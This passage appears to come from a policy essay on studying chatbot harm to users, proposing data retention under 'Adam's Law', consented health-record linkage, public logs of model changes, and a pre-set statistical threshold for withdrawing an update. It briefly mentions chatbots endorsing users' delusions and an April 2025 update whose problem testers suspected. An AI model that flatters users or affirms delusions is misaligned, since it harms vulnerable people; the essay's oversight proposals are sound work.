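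Researchers need access to conversations that ended well, not just those that ended badly. Adam's Law requires companies to keep the relevant chats for at least three years if they know that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot. This will help courts, but researchers who had only those records would have nothing to compare them with. A small random sample of other children's conversations, kept under the same rules, would show whether the chatbot had behaved unusually with the children who came to harm. It would also mean storing the private conversations of children who are well, so families should be able to refuse.

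Hanson points out that removing names and places from a conversation to protect privacy can also remove the context that made it worrying, while leaving them in makes people easier to identify. Analysing the chats in a secure setting would reduce the risk of identification.

Linking users' chatbot accounts to their health records, with their consent, would show what happened to them after they stopped logging in. Hanson warns that those who refuse or later withdraw consent may be the people at greatest risk. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by comparing chatbot use among those who consent with anonymous totals for everyone else.

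Public records of model changes would be the easiest improvement. Adam's Law already requires a risk assessment before each substantial change, so companies will have to track those changes. If they also published the date of each change, what it altered and which users received it first, outside researchers could check whether distress rose or fell at the same time. These records would expose no private conversations and few trade secrets.

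The last change is to decide in advance what result would lead to action. Suppose a company gives an update to a million users. Among a million users of the old version, clinicians confirm about 50 cases a week in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion. The company commits to withdrawing the update if confirmed cases among users who have it reach 80 in a week. If the update is no worse than the old version, chance would trigger a needless withdrawal in about one week in 18,000. If the update doubles the rate, the company would catch it in the first week about 98 percent of the time. These figures assume that cases occur independently and that the clinicians' standards stay the same.

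A rule like this would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI's testers suspected a problem but had no measurement to weigh against users' approval. Because the rule is based on the chatbot's replies rather than on illness, it suits easy, reversible steps such as a rollback. For a time limit or a ban, legislators could specify a health outcome and a review date, and let the restriction lapse if the promised study finds no benefit or never takes place.
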